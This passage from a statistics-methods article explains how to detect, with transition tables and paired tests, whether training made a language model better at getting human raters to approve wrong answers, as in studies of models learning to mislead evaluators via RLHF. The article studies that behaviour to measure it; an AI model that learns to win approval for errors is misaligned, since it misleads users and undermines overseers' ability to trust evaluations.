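How much human raters agree seems to depend heavily on the task. Nine people who rated 300 model responses for *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, far above the 0.63 for programs. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated some pairs of responses again after a long delay, with the order reversed, and every new rating was within one point of the old one on a five-point scale. That is good consistency, but on the five-step scale that Wen and colleagues used, a single step from "unsure" to 75% confident turns a rejection into an approval.

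Automatic judges vary as well. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the language-model judge Luna assessed 82 cases twice and gave the same verdict both times on 71 of them. Another judge, Jev, outputs a probability that an answer meets a criterion. Over five passes on one dataset, it changed its verdict at least once on about 3% of the cases. Those cases all had an average probability within 0.1 of 0.5, where one would expect flips because *p*(1 − *p*) is largest at 0.5.

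Human inconsistency can be systematic. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined two collections of human feedback and found that inconsistent annotators leaned in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent ones changed the majority view on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. People may have less settled views about harm than about whether a program works, so the figure may not carry over to verdicts on correctness. A shared lean barely affects the comparison in a transition table if both models' answers are assigned at random to the same pool of raters. But if a developer hires one group to judge the earlier model and another group six months later to judge the later one, a difference between the groups would appear as a net flow.

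### Lucky guesses and one-letter answers

On multiple-choice tests, some correct answers are lucky guesses, and a lucky guess can turn into an unlucky one without any loss of knowledge. Harmon and colleagues estimate how many of the broken answers in their comparison arose this way. They assume that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the *k* options. Wrong answers then make up (*k* − 1)/*k* of all guesses, so for every *k* − 1 wrong answers there is one lucky guess. A model with accuracy *a* has a share of lucky guesses equal to

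$$x = \frac{1-a}{k-1}.$$

With four options and 30% wrong answers, 10% of the answers are lucky. For an answer to break by chance, the earlier model must guess luckily and the later model must be wrong. If these two events are independent, the expected share is

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,\bigl(1-a_{\text{after}}\bigr).$$

The formula for chance repairs gives the same value. Harmon and colleagues subtract this value from the observed shares of broken and repaired answers, and set any negative result to zero.

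Two models that guess independently on two-option questions illustrate the idea. Each is right half the time, so 25% of the items go from correct to wrong. The formula also gives 25%, and the corrected figure is zero. In a more typical case, accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on four-option questions, with 10% of answers broken and none repaired. The formula gives 2%, which leaves 8%. (The paper puts the corrected figure for this example at about 6%, which doesn't match its own formula.)

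The independence assumption is a problem because a model that doesn't know an answer before training often won't know it afterwards either. Suppose that, both before and after training, a model knows the same 60% of the answers on a four-option test and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is 70% both times. It guesses a quarter of the unknown items correctly the first time, then gets three quarters of those wrong the second time, so 7.5% of all items go from right to wrong by chance. The formula gives only 3%, and the other 4.5% would look like forgetting.

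The assumption of even guessing can fail more severely. A model might always answer B before training and always answer A after it, on a two-option test where each letter is correct half the time. Half the items would then go from correct to wrong and half from wrong to correct, even though the model's answers never depended on the questions. Subtracting 25% for chance from each group would still leave 25% of items apparently forgotten and 25% apparently learned.

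The rerun in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* may have come close to this. B made up 88.5% of answers before training, and a single letter made up about 98% after it. If that letter was B, the two models must have agreed on at least 86.5% of the questions, so few answers could have changed. If it was A, they must have disagreed on at least about 86%, and the both-wrong set would be small because two different answers to a two-option question can't both be wrong.

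An analyst can detect a shift in letter preference by sorting the flips by the correct letter. If nearly all the broken answers have B as the correct option and nearly all the repaired ones have A, the flips reflect a shift toward answering A rather than a change in knowledge. The analyst can also ask every question twice, with the options swapped the second time. A model that always gives the same letter will get exactly one of the two versions right.

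### When the gold label is wrong

Running the models again or hiring more raters doesn't help with a wrong gold label, since the same error applies every time. It also doesn't cancel from net flows. Consider the questions where training leaves the answer's true correctness unchanged. Let α be the share of correct answers that the gold label marks as wrong, and β the share of wrong answers that it marks as correct. If these errors affect both models' answers alike and are unrelated to the verdicts, the expected net flow from WR to WA in the table is

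$$(1-\beta) \times (\text{true net flow WR}{\to}\text{WA}) + \alpha \times (\text{true net flow CR}{\to}\text{CA}).$$

Suppose both models answer 800 questions correctly, and clearer explanations after training win raters' approval for a net 80 of those answers, while raters treat wrong answers the same as before. If a strict answer key marks 10% of the correct answers as wrong but never marks a wrong answer as correct, eight of the 80 will appear in the table as wrong answers that now get past raters, so part of a real improvement will look like the problem the developer is worried about.

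Errors that affect one model more than the other create a different bias. Suppose training changes the answer format, and the grading software then marks 10% of the later model's correct answers wrong. If that model is right 60% of the time, it will seem to have broken 6% of all answers, with no errors in the opposite direction to offset them.

Label errors are also concentrated in WA and CR, the states where the rater and the gold label disagree, because a wrong label is one cause of disagreement. If raters approve 95% of 500 correct answers and 20% of 500 wrong ones, and 5% of the gold labels in each group are wrong, about 119 answers will appear as WA, and about 24 of them, or a fifth, will really be correct.

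In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) planted a false claim in each set of source passages and had three language models answer questions from the altered passages. The same models then judged the answers against the original passages. An automatic label recorded whether each answer repeated the planted claim. If a judge flagged an answer that did not repeat the claim, this looked like a false alarm.

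A person then reviewed 25 of these apparent false alarms and confirmed none of them. In 22 cases, the answer contained another error. For instance, one answer avoided a planted claim about the US Securities and Exchange Commission but linked the agency to a lease accounting rule that came from another body. Two cases were mistakes in the automatic label, and one was unclear. A transition table would count the 22 answers as correct and rejected (CR), although they were wrong and the judge rightly rejected them (WR).

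This was a small check by one reviewer on deliberately chosen cases, so it can't show how common such errors are. Even with no false alarms in 25 cases, the true share among similar cases could be as high as about 12%. But the same review confirmed 52 of the 54 cases in which the label and the judge agreed. Most of the problems were in cases where they disagreed, which are also the cases an analyst would examine for a result.

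Some of the movement between cells may be noise, which is a good reason to read the decisive items by hand. In the invented 200-item table, WR→WA contains 24 items, which one careful person could check in a day or two. That person shouldn't know which model wrote an answer or what the rater decided. They should also read a sample from other cells, because checking WR→WA alone can only remove items from it, not find items that belong there but were put in other cells.

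### False moves in employment surveys

Government statisticians have faced the same problem for decades. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Measuring labor force flows* (1985) explains that the monthly US employment figures give only net changes. To count gross flows, statisticians have to match each person's answers from month to month, and any mistake in the survey can then create a false move.

Even a small error rate can produce many false changes. Suppose the survey puts a person in the wrong category 2% of the time, independently each month. Then 3.9% of the people whose status never changed will appear to have changed it. If only 1% of people really change status in a month, about four fifths of the recorded changes are false.

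Poterba and Summers (1986), in *Reporting Errors and Labor Market Dynamics*, used repeat interviews to estimate how often such errors occur, then adjusted the flows. They caution that their results depend on assumptions about how the errors arise. Their earlier paper, *Adjusting the Gross Changes Data*, concluded that the usual figures overstated movement into and out of the labor force by several hundred percent. Abowd and Zellner (1985), in *Estimating Gross Labor-Force Flows*, made a similar but smaller correction for false moves, which reduced the estimated flows by between 8% and 49% on average. Correcting a 300% overstatement would require a 75% cut, so the choice of method appears to matter.

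The repeat interview can be adapted for a transition table, but the rest of the survey's method fits less well. The survey is designed to recover a fact, since a person either had a job that week or didn't. If 40% of qualified raters would approve an argument, there is no true verdict to recover, so it makes more sense to estimate that percentage.

### Expected counts and repeat runs

To estimate it, a developer can have each model answer every question several times and give the answers to different raters. Instead of one state, each item then has a share of its answers in each of the four. Let $\pi_i(s)$ be the share of the earlier model's answers to item *i* that are in state *s*, and $\rho_i(t)$ the share of the later model's answers in state *t*. The expected count in a cell is

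$$E(s \to t) = \sum_i \pi_i(s)\,\rho_i(t).$$

Suppose the earlier and later models each give four wrong answers to a question, and raters approve one of the earlier model's answers and three of the later model's. If we compare every earlier answer with every later one, as Wang recommends for measuring noise, the question adds 9/16 to WR→WA, 1/16 to WA→WR, and 3/16 to each of the two cells where nothing changes. The net flow from WR to WA is 1/2, which equals the rise in approval from 1/4 to 3/4.

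The share of correct attempts contains information that a single answer loses. Qin and colleagues point out that a model has partly regressed if it used to solve a problem on all 16 attempts and now solves it on 12, but a single new answer would still be correct three times out of four.

Averaging over many answers per problem also makes smaller changes detectable. On a test of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that the smallest detectable difference between two typical models is about 8 points with one answer per problem and 2 to 4 points with many. Averaging does not remove the chance variation from which questions are on the test.

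Taking a majority vote among several raters does little to stop borderline items from flipping. With five raters, it cuts the expected flow in each direction from 16% to about 5% when the approval probability is 0.2, but only from 24% to 22% when the probability is 0.4. Recording the share of raters who approved avoids this problem.

Expected counts remove much of the luck from the table, but the gross flows stay inflated. With *p* = *q* = 0.4, the expected count in WR→WA is still 24 out of 100. To find out how much of that is noise, the developer needs a baseline table in which every move is noise. The developer can make one by running and judging the earlier model twice, with the same questions, settings and software but fresh raters.

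A second baseline for the later model makes the comparison exact. For one item, the chance of a verdict flip in either direction is

$$(1-p)\,q + p\,(1-q) = p(1-p) + q(1-q) + (q-p)^2.$$

Judging the earlier model twice produces a flip with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and judging the later model twice produces one with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). The first two terms on the right add up to the average of these two baselines. Subtracting that average leaves the mean of (*q* − *p*)², which is zero only if no item's chance of approval changed. Suppose half the items go from 0.2 to 0.8 and the other half from 0.8 to 0.2. The net flow is zero, but 68% of the verdicts flip, which is 36 percentage points more than the 32% in each baseline.

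Faghih and colleagues report figures that allow this comparison, but only for correctness. They counted how many wordings of each mathematics problem a model solved. After a switch to a larger model, that number rose for 24% of the problems and fell for 5%, on average. When they reran the same model, it rose for 3% to 6% and fell for 3% to 6%. The gains from the larger model are clearly real, but the losses are no more frequent than in a rerun.

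Human judging is expensive, so a developer may be able to afford to repeat it for only some items. Those items should be a random sample, because rechecking only the ones that moved from WR to WA would bias that cell's count downward. If *p* and *q* are both 0.4, a new rater will reject 60% of the later answers in that cell, and the count will shrink sharply. Rechecking the items that stayed in WR would offset some of that drop, since the new rater would move 40% of them to WA.

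## Which paired test answers which question?

If chance alone moves items between two cells, about as many should go one way as the other. A paired test calculates how often chance would produce an imbalance at least as large as the one in the table. For a single yes-or-no outcome, such as whether an answer is correct or whether a rater approved it, the usual choice is McNemar's test, published in 1947. Testing whether training helped wrong answers more than correct ones, or testing the whole table at once, requires a different calculation.

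### One coin toss per discordant pair

In *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations*, Gwozdz and Both (2025) gave two language models 28 questions about fire safety. When the questions were in English with no supporting material, both models answered 14 correctly and both got 5 wrong. On the other nine, GPT-4o-mini was right and Gemini 2.0 Flash was wrong. These nine questions, where the two results differ, are called discordant pairs. If the models were equally accurate, the discordant pairs would behave like nine fair coin flips, each equally likely to favor either model. The chance that all nine would favor the same model is then 2 × (1/2)⁹, or 0.0039, which is the p-value in the paper.

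The same reasoning works for verdicts before and after training. The approval rate before training is the probability that raters approve both answers to an item plus the probability that they approve only the earlier one. The rate after training is the probability that they approve both plus the probability that they approve only the later one. If the two rates are equal, raters are as likely to approve only the earlier answer as only the later one, so an item whose verdict changed is equally likely to have gained or lost approval.

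Let *b* be the number of items that changed in one direction, *c* the number that changed in the other, and *n* = *b* + *c*. With no net change, *b* behaves like the number of heads in *n* tosses. The exact p-value adds up the probabilities of all splits at least as uneven as the observed one (and is 1 if *b* = *c*):

$$p_{\text{exact}} = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{n}{k}\frac{1}{2^n}.$$

The chi-square version replaces the coin tosses with a normal curve. The standard deviation of *b* − *c* is √*n*, so the analyst computes

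$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

and compares it with the chi-square distribution on one degree of freedom, where a value above 3.84 means p < 0.05.

The exact test is stricter than it looks, because its p-values come in steps. With 18 discordant pairs, a 14:4 split gives 0.031 and a 13:5 split gives 0.096, with nothing in between. An analyst who requires p < 0.05 would therefore raise a false alarm only 3.1% of the time. The mid-p version compensates by counting only half the probability of the observed split in each direction, which for unequal *b* and *c* gives

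$$p_{\text{mid}} = p_{\text{exact}} - \binom{n}{b}\frac{1}{2^n}.$$

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake calculated how often each version of the McNemar test raises a false alarm in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (2013). They covered 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs, using a 5% threshold. The exact test's false alarm rate was below 3% in 88% of the scenarios. The chi-square test's rate went over 5% in 29% of them, but never above 5.4%. The mid-p test's rate never went over 5%, and the test was almost as good as the chi-square test at detecting real changes. The researchers recommend against ever reporting the exact test.

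Not everyone follows that advice. NVIDIA's *Comparing Evaluation Runs*, the documentation for a tool that counts flips in correctness between two models, describes an exact test. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) also describe one in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, where they test whether compressing a model has made it less accurate. They use a one-sided p-value, which leaves out the factor of two, because they are looking only for losses. An analyst who also wants to detect a fall in approval should keep the factor of two.

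The chi-square and exact versions can disagree even on large test sets. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, reports two models that differ by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions. The chi-square test gives p = 0.049 and the exact test gives p = 0.054. The difference between these p-values isn't substantive, but they fall on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold, so someone who picks the version after seeing both can choose whether to call the result significant.

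### What goes wrong without the pairing

In the invented 200-item table, accuracy rises from 50% to 50.5%. Treating the two accuracies as coming from separate sets of questions gives a standard error of 5.0 points for the difference. The paired calculation gives 2.9 points, because only 33 of the 200 answers changed between right and wrong. The overestimate is often larger for compressed models, which change fewer answers. In a typical case from Kübler and colleagues, with accuracy around 50% and 10% of answers flipping, the unpaired standard error is about 2.2 times too large, so an analyst could dismiss a real loss of accuracy as noise.

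The unpaired formula can also understate the standard error. In the earlier example, the model switches from always answering B to always answering A. On 200 questions, every answer changes, so the paired standard error is 7.1 points, but the unpaired formula gives 5.0.

Another mistake is to run the ordinary chi-square test of association on the table of correctness before and after training. For the 200-item table, the chi-square statistic is about 90, which is very large, but it only shows that the later model mostly gets the same questions right as the earlier one.

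Items that didn't change don't affect McNemar's test. Kübler and colleagues conclude that developers who only want to detect a loss of accuracy can save money by removing questions that are unlikely to flip. Removing them would be a mistake for a transition table, because the unchanged items are needed to calculate every share and rate.

### The 200-item table

These are the results for the invented table:

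| Outcome tested | Items | Split | Exact p | Mid-p | Chi-square p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | all 200 | 17 repaired, 16 broken | 1 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Verdict | all 200 | 49 gained approval, 12 lost it | 0.000002 | 0.000001 | 0.000002 |
| Verdict | 83 both-wrong | 24 gained approval, 5 lost it | 0.0005 | 0.0003 | 0.0004 |
| Verdict | 84 both-correct | 14 gained approval, 4 lost it | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.018 |

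Training changed whether 33 answers were correct, even though the p-value for correctness is 1. That p-value doesn't show that the two models are equally accurate, because the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 6. The models could still differ by an amount that many developers would care about.

The test on all verdicts confirms that approval rose, but it combines every way an item can gain or lose approval. Testing whether raters became more willing to accept answers that were wrong both before and after training requires the both-wrong set, where a split of 24 to 5 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

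### Did wrong answers gain more than correct ones?

The p-value is about 0.0005 for the both-wrong set and 0.03 for the both-correct set. This difference does not show that training did more for wrong answers, because each test compares one net gain with zero, not with the other gain. A p-value also depends on the number of items. If the both-correct set were twice as large and verdicts changed in the same proportions, the split would be 28:8 and the exact p-value would fall from 0.03 to about 0.001.

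To compare the gains directly, one needs the size and the standard error of each. For a set of *m* items, the net gain is *d* = (*b* − *c*)/*m*, and its standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}(d) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{b+c}{m} - d^2\right)}.$$

This follows from the variance that Kübler and colleagues derive for a paired difference. (McNemar's test drops the *d*² because it assumes a net change of zero. That assumption makes no sense when comparing two changes that may both be real.)

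The both-wrong set has a net gain of 22.9 points with a standard error of 6.0, and the both-correct set has a net gain of 11.9 points with a standard error of 4.9. The sets share no questions, so if we treat the items as independent, the variances add:

$$22.9 - 11.9 = 11.0, \qquad \sqrt{6.0^2 + 4.9^2} \approx 7.7, \qquad z = \frac{11.0}{7.7} \approx 1.4.$$

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.15. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −4 to 26 points, so wrong answers may have gained much more than correct ones, or slightly less.

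The comparison with correct answers matters because training might make all of a model's explanations more fluent, leading raters to approve more answers of every sort. That would be fairly innocent, but the both-wrong set alone would look just as bad as if the model had become better specifically at defending errors. Telling the two apart requires the comparison, and 200 items aren't enough to do it here. A developer with only the two separate p-values can say that approval rose in both sets, but not that it rose more for wrong answers.

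The innocent version is still harmful, because raters approve 19 more wrong answers in the both-wrong set regardless of what happened to the correct ones, and users will run into those errors.

The answer can also depend on the scale. Before training, raters had rejected 50 of the 83 wrong answers but only 24 of the 84 correct ones, so approval of correct answers had much less room to rise. Of the answers they had rejected, raters newly approved 48% of the wrong ones (24 of 50) and 58% of the correct ones (14 of 24), so correct answers did better on this scale. The two groups hardly differ in the share of changed verdicts that went from rejection to approval, which was 83% for wrong answers and 78% for correct ones. Percentage points are the natural scale for counting how many more errors get through, but the analyst should choose the scale before looking at the results.

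### Testing the whole table

McNemar's test requires an outcome with two values, but the transition table has four states. Statisticians have extended the test to larger square tables in two main ways.

The Stuart–Maxwell test checks whether the row totals differ from the column totals by more than chance. In the 200-item table, the row total minus the column total is −13 for CA, 12 for CR, −24 for WA and 25 for WR. Since these always add up to zero, the test uses only three of them, in a list *u*. It weighs them by a matrix *V* that reflects how much each difference would vary by chance:

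$$S = u^{\mathsf T} V^{-1} u, \qquad V_{ii} = r_i + c_i - 2n_{ii}, \qquad V_{ij} = -(n_{ij} + n_{ji}).$$

Here *r* and *c* are the row and column totals and *n* is the count in a cell. The result is 22.9 on three degrees of freedom, with a p-value of about 0.00004. The mix of states therefore changed, as expected given how much approval rose.

Bowker's test checks for symmetry, meaning that every cell has the same expected count as its reverse. It adds up McNemar's chi-square for each pair of opposite cells:

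$$B = \sum_{i<j} \frac{(n_{ij} - n_{ji})^2}{n_{ij} + n_{ji}}.$$

| Opposite cells | Counts | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| WR→WA and WA→WR | 24 and 5 | 12.4 |
| CR→CA and CA→CR | 14 and 4 | 5.6 |
| WR→CA and CA→WR | 7 and 2 | 2.8 |
| CR→WA and WA→CR | 4 and 1 | 1.8 |
| CA→WA and WA→CA | 8 and 6 | 0.3 |
| WR→CR and CR→WR | 3 and 2 | 0.2 |

The total is 23.1 on six degrees of freedom, for a p-value of about 0.0008. (With so few items in some rows, this is approximate.)

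Symmetry is a stricter condition than equal margins. Suppose ten items move from WR to WA, ten from WA to CA and ten from CA to WR, and nothing else changes. Every state loses as many items as it gains, so the Stuart–Maxwell statistic is zero. Bowker's statistic is 30, because no items move in the opposite directions. If training changed nothing, noise alone should give a symmetric table, so Bowker's test is the better check for any systematic change.

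Biologists use the same tests to compare two DNA sequences, with the four bases as the states. Naser-Khdour, Minh and colleagues (2019), in *The Prevalence and Impact of Model Violations in Phylogenetic Analysis*, also subtract the Stuart–Maxwell statistic from Bowker's to test for asymmetry that the margins don't explain. In the 200-item table, the difference is only 0.2 on three degrees of freedom, which gives no sign of circular movement like that in the 30-item example.

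These test results do not identify which cell is responsible. Table B from the earlier comparison has the same margins as the 200-item table, but no items in WR→WA. Its three nonzero pairs of opposite cells are 25 against 0, 12 against 0 and 12 against 0, and both statistics equal 49. An analyst who knew only that both tests were highly significant could not tell whether raters had started to accept old errors or the model had started to make new ones. Naser-Khdour and colleagues describe a similar limit for DNA, where the symmetry test detects that an assumption has failed without showing which one, and even all three tests together rarely identify it.

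The contributions to Bowker's statistic can help locate an asymmetry, but choosing which pair of opposite cells to test by its large contribution makes a false alarm more likely. One remedy is to test every pair separately and divide the 5% threshold by the number of pairs. *Testing Spatial Symmetry Using Contingency Tables Based on Nearest Neighbor Relations* follows an overall test with pairwise ones for three kinds of trees, and finds asymmetry only between maples and white oaks. With six pairs, the threshold is 0.0083. In the 200-item table, the p-value for WR and WA is 0.0005, well below the threshold, while the p-value for CR and CA is 0.03, above it. These results still don't establish that the first flow is larger than the second, for the reasons given above. A developer who is worried about WR→WA can name it as the main test before collecting any verdicts, and that test then needs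 no correction.

### What the published human results allow

Wen and colleagues published neither a McNemar test nor the counts it requires, but their percentages narrow those counts down. With the task-specific reward on the reading task, the false positive rates of 41.0% and 65.1% fit 34 and 54 approvals out of 83 questions. In programming, 29.6% and 47.9% fit 21 and 34 approvals out of 71. For each pair of percentages, no other number of questions up to 125 produces both.

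This is an inference. No number of questions up to 125 gives both of the rates for the general reward (46.7% and 70.2%), so at least those percentages must have come about in some other way, perhaps because some answers received more than one verdict. If that also happened in the other comparisons, 83 and 71 could be wrong.

Taking those numbers at face value, the net gains are 20 and 13 questions. The p-value depends on how many verdicts changed in the opposite direction:

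| | Fewest changes | Exact p | Most changes | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 20:0 | 0.000002 | 49:29 | 0.03 |
| Programming | 13:0 | 0.0002 | 34:21 | 0.1 |

The reading result is significant for every possible split, but the programming result is significant only if no more than 12 questions went from approval to rejection.

The 34:21 split is possible but far-fetched, because raters would have had to reject the later program on all 21 questions where they had approved the earlier one. If the verdicts on the two programs were unrelated, the expected split would be about 24:11, with a p-value of 0.04. If some problems make errors hard to spot in either program, fewer verdicts would have changed, and the p-value would be even lower. So the programming result probably passes the usual threshold, but a reader can't confirm this without the counts.

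The paper's t-tests use raters as the unit, which is a sensible way to check whether other raters of the same kind would also do worse on the later model. McNemar's test uses questions as the unit and checks whether other questions of the same kind would show the same shift. Both tests are needed, because a few tricky questions could mislead many raters, and a few careless raters could approve many wrong answers.

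Unlike the false positive rate, the t-tests also count rejected correct answers as mistakes. The programming result comes from only ten raters, nine of whom did worse on the later model. A sign test, which uses only the direction of each rater's change, gives p = 0.02. The t-test also uses the size of each change and gives p = 0.049.

Readers can't calculate the contrast between wrong and correct answers for this study, because the paper doesn't report approval rates for the both-correct set. The margins are weak evidence that wrong answers gained more approval, since wrong answers account for nearly all of the increase with the general reward. But the margins include repaired and broken answers, and they have no standard errors.

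### Questions that share a passage or a rater

McNemar's test treats each discordant pair as a separate coin toss. In practice several questions may be about the same story. If the later model finds a persuasive but irrelevant quotation in that story, it may win approval for several wrong answers at once, which is more like one coin toss than several. (A story that is just difficult matters less, because it affects the verdicts both before and after training and largely cancels out.)

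The usual correction multiplies the variance by the design effect,

$$\mathrm{DE} = 1 + (\bar m - 1)\,\rho,$$

where $\bar m$ is the average number of items per passage and ρ is the correlation between the changes on two items from the same passage. Suppose the questions in the 200-item table come four to a passage in each set, with a correlation of 0.2. The design effect is then 1.6. Dividing the chi-square values by it raises the p-value for the both-wrong set from 0.0004 to 0.005, and the one for the both-correct set from 0.018 to 0.06. The second result is no longer significant, even though no count has changed.

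When questions fall into large groups, even a tiny correlation within groups can greatly increase the number of questions needed to detect a difference between models. Kotawala examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The fourth and fifth models differed by 6.6 points, a gap that about 430 independent questions would normally be enough to detect. But the gap was concentrated in certain subjects. The correlation within subjects was only 0.036, but with about 859 questions per subject, it produced a design effect of 31.5. This raised the required number of questions to 13,621, more than the test contains.

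How the questions are grouped also affects the answer. The test was too small for four of the nine comparisons between neighboring models in the ranking if all questions were independent, and for six if they were grouped by subject. It was too small for five if each subject was split in half, and for all nine if questions were grouped by difficulty. Passage is an obvious way to group reading questions. The choice is less clear for programming problems, which an analyst might group by type of algorithm or by contest.

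NVIDIA's tool pairs results by question and by repeat. Five repeats of one question are not five independent pairs, so the analyst should treat them as a group or average them before running the test.

A clustered bootstrap accounts for questions that share a passage, without a formula for the design effect. The analyst draws passages at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original test, including all of a passage's questions each time it is drawn. The analyst then rebuilds the transition table, records the net flows and the contrast, and repeats the whole process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results for each quantity is its 95% confidence interval. The method works poorly with only a handful of passages, because a few of them can dominate every draw.

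Raters are harder to handle, because the two verdicts on an item come from different people. A lenient rater who judges many of the later model's answers will push several items towards approval at once. Random assignment stops this from favoring either model on average, but it doesn't make those verdicts independent. Resampling whole raters would also break up the pairs, since it could keep the verdict on one answer and drop the verdict on the other.

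A mixed model can account for passages and raters together. It is a regression on the individual verdicts, for example

$$\log\frac{P(\text{approve})}{P(\text{reject})} = \alpha + \beta\,L + \gamma\,W + \delta\,(L \times W) + \text{item} + \text{passage} + \text{rater},$$

where *L* is 1 for the later model's answer and *W* is 1 for an item in the both-wrong set. The last three terms allow some items, passages and raters to attract more approvals than others. The coefficient β is the effect of training on correct answers, and δ is the extra effect on wrong ones, so a test of δ is a test of the contrast (on the scale of odds instead of percentage points). The analyst should also let the effect of training vary between passages and between raters. Otherwise the model allows for a lenient rater but not for one whom the later model's style particularly impresses.

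Ten raters, as in the programming task, are too few to estimate that variation well. Refitting the model ten times, leaving out a different rater each time, is a sensible way to check whether the result depends on one person.

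## What can be concluded when a cell holds only a few questions?

If 250 questions were spread evenly over sixteen cells, each cell would hold fewer than 16. Real questions are spread unevenly because most keep their state. In the invented 200-item table, 120 items are on the diagonal, and the other 80 fall into twelve cells. Two of those cells together hold 38 items, while seven hold five or fewer. Sampling by correctness can leave even fewer questions in some cells. Wen and colleagues drew 50 mixed questions, on which only one model was right, to cover eight cells, an average of about six per cell.

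### The floor under the p-value

In *PolyRoute*, Khan and Kumar (2026) tested how well small models route customer messages in twelve languages to the right department. They trained one model with dedicated examples in all twelve languages, and another without those in Tamil, Bengali, Korean and Arabic. On the 103 test messages in these four languages, the first model scored 93.2% and the second 90.3%. The difference was three messages, with an exact p-value of 0.25. These figures are only possible if the first model got three messages right that the second got wrong, and the second got none right that the first got wrong.

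The result could not have been more one-sided, and 0.25 is the lowest p-value that three discordant pairs can give. If all *n* discordant pairs go the same way, the two-sided exact p-value is

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n = 2^{1-n}.$$

The smallest possible p-value from the exact test is 0.0625 with five discordant pairs and 0.031 with six. So if five approved correct answers turn into approved wrong ones and none go back, the change is not significant at the 5% level, however many other questions there are. The mid-p version halves the smallest possible p-value to 2⁻ⁿ for n discordant pairs, so five can be enough.

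| Split | Exact p | Mid-p | Chi-square p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3:0 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.083 |
| 4:0 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.046 |
| 5:0 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.025 |
| 6:0 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| 7:1 | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.034 |
| 7:2 (WR↔CA in the 200-item table) | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.096 |
| 4:1 (CR↔WA in the 200-item table) | 0.375 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

Fagerland and colleagues take the 7:1 split from a study of 21 children who had stem cell transplants. Seven developed over-reactive airways, a possible sign of lung complications, and one child's airways returned to normal. Whether this split is statistically significant depends on the version of the test.

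Their calculations, which use the exact probabilities of all possible results rather than simulations, support using mid-p for such small samples. With 10 to 30 pairs in total and a 5% threshold, the exact test raised a false alarm 0.9% of the time on average, the mid-p test 2.1%, and the chi-square test 3.5%. These averages are low partly because in many scenarios the outcomes are nearly always or nearly never positive, so hardly any pairs are discordant. Because the exact test is more cautious, it also needed more pairs to detect a 25-point change with 80% probability, an average of 49 compared with 43 for mid-p.

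An analyst still needs the exact test to guarantee a false positive rate of at most 5% for the number of discordant pairs actually in the table. With eight discordant pairs, the mid-p test treats a 7:1 split as significant, although eight fair coin tosses come out at least that uneven 7% of the time. The mid-p test's false positive rate stayed below 5% in the calculations only because they average over all the numbers of discordant pairs that could have occurred.

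Gwozdz and Both left out the p-value when there were fewer than five discordant pairs. That is sensible, although six would be a more natural cutoff for the exact test they used.

### What an empty cell means

Suppose that none of the 30 correct answers that raters rejected before training (the CR row) became wrong and rejected (WR). If the true rate of this move is π, the probability of seeing no cases among 30 is (1 − π)³⁰. This falls to 5% when π is 9.5%, so any rate up to 9.5% is reasonably compatible with the empty cell. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the general formula for the upper limit after zero events among *n*. At 95% confidence it is

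$$\pi_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation is known as the rule of three, and here it gives 10%.

If the question is how often answers in a given state make the move, the right *n* is the row total. In Table B, the earlier example with the same margins, none of the 60 items in the WR row are in WR→WA, so the upper limit is 4.9% of the wrong answers that raters used to reject. If the row is empty, the table contains no information about what happens to answers in that state.

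The upper limit isn't an estimate of how common a move is. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety data, warns that using it as one can make a side effect nobody has seen look more common than it is. An empty cell in a transition table can mislead in the same way. In the 200-item table, WA→CR holds one item out of 40, or 2.5%, while an empty cell in the 30-item CR row would have an upper limit of 9.5%. The higher figure doesn't show that the second move is more common.

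A developer can also use the formula to plan how many answers to collect. To show that fewer than 2% of approved correct answers became approved wrong ones, the developer would need 149 approved correct answers, and none of them could have made that change. A single case would raise the upper limit to about 3.1%. Answers and verdicts often vary between runs, so the cell is unlikely to be empty.

Zero cases also mean little if the test could not have detected any. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm in a trial before accepting that they found none. In the reading task with the Belphins, for instance, the gold label covers only the chosen option, so an answer whose argument went from sound to nonsensical would not count as broken if it still chose the correct option.

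All this assumes the items are a sample from a much larger set of questions. *Missing data as data* points out that a count of zero is stronger evidence when the sample covers nearly the whole population. If a product only answers the same 200 questions, and the developer has tested all of them, an empty cell means no question made that transition in that run. Another run or another rater might still give a different result.

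### Intervals for small shares and small differences

For a cell that isn't empty, the usual textbook interval is the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. In the 200-item table, CA→WR holds 2 of the 70 answers in its row, or 2.9%, so the interval runs from −1.0% to 6.8%. The lower limit is negative because the interval relies on a normal curve, which doesn't fit small counts. In any row of 14 items or more, a count of one, two or three gives a lower limit below zero.

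The Wilson interval avoids this. For *x* items out of *n*, with *z* = 1.96, it is

$$\frac{x + z^2/2}{n + z^2} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{\frac{x(n-x)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4}}.$$

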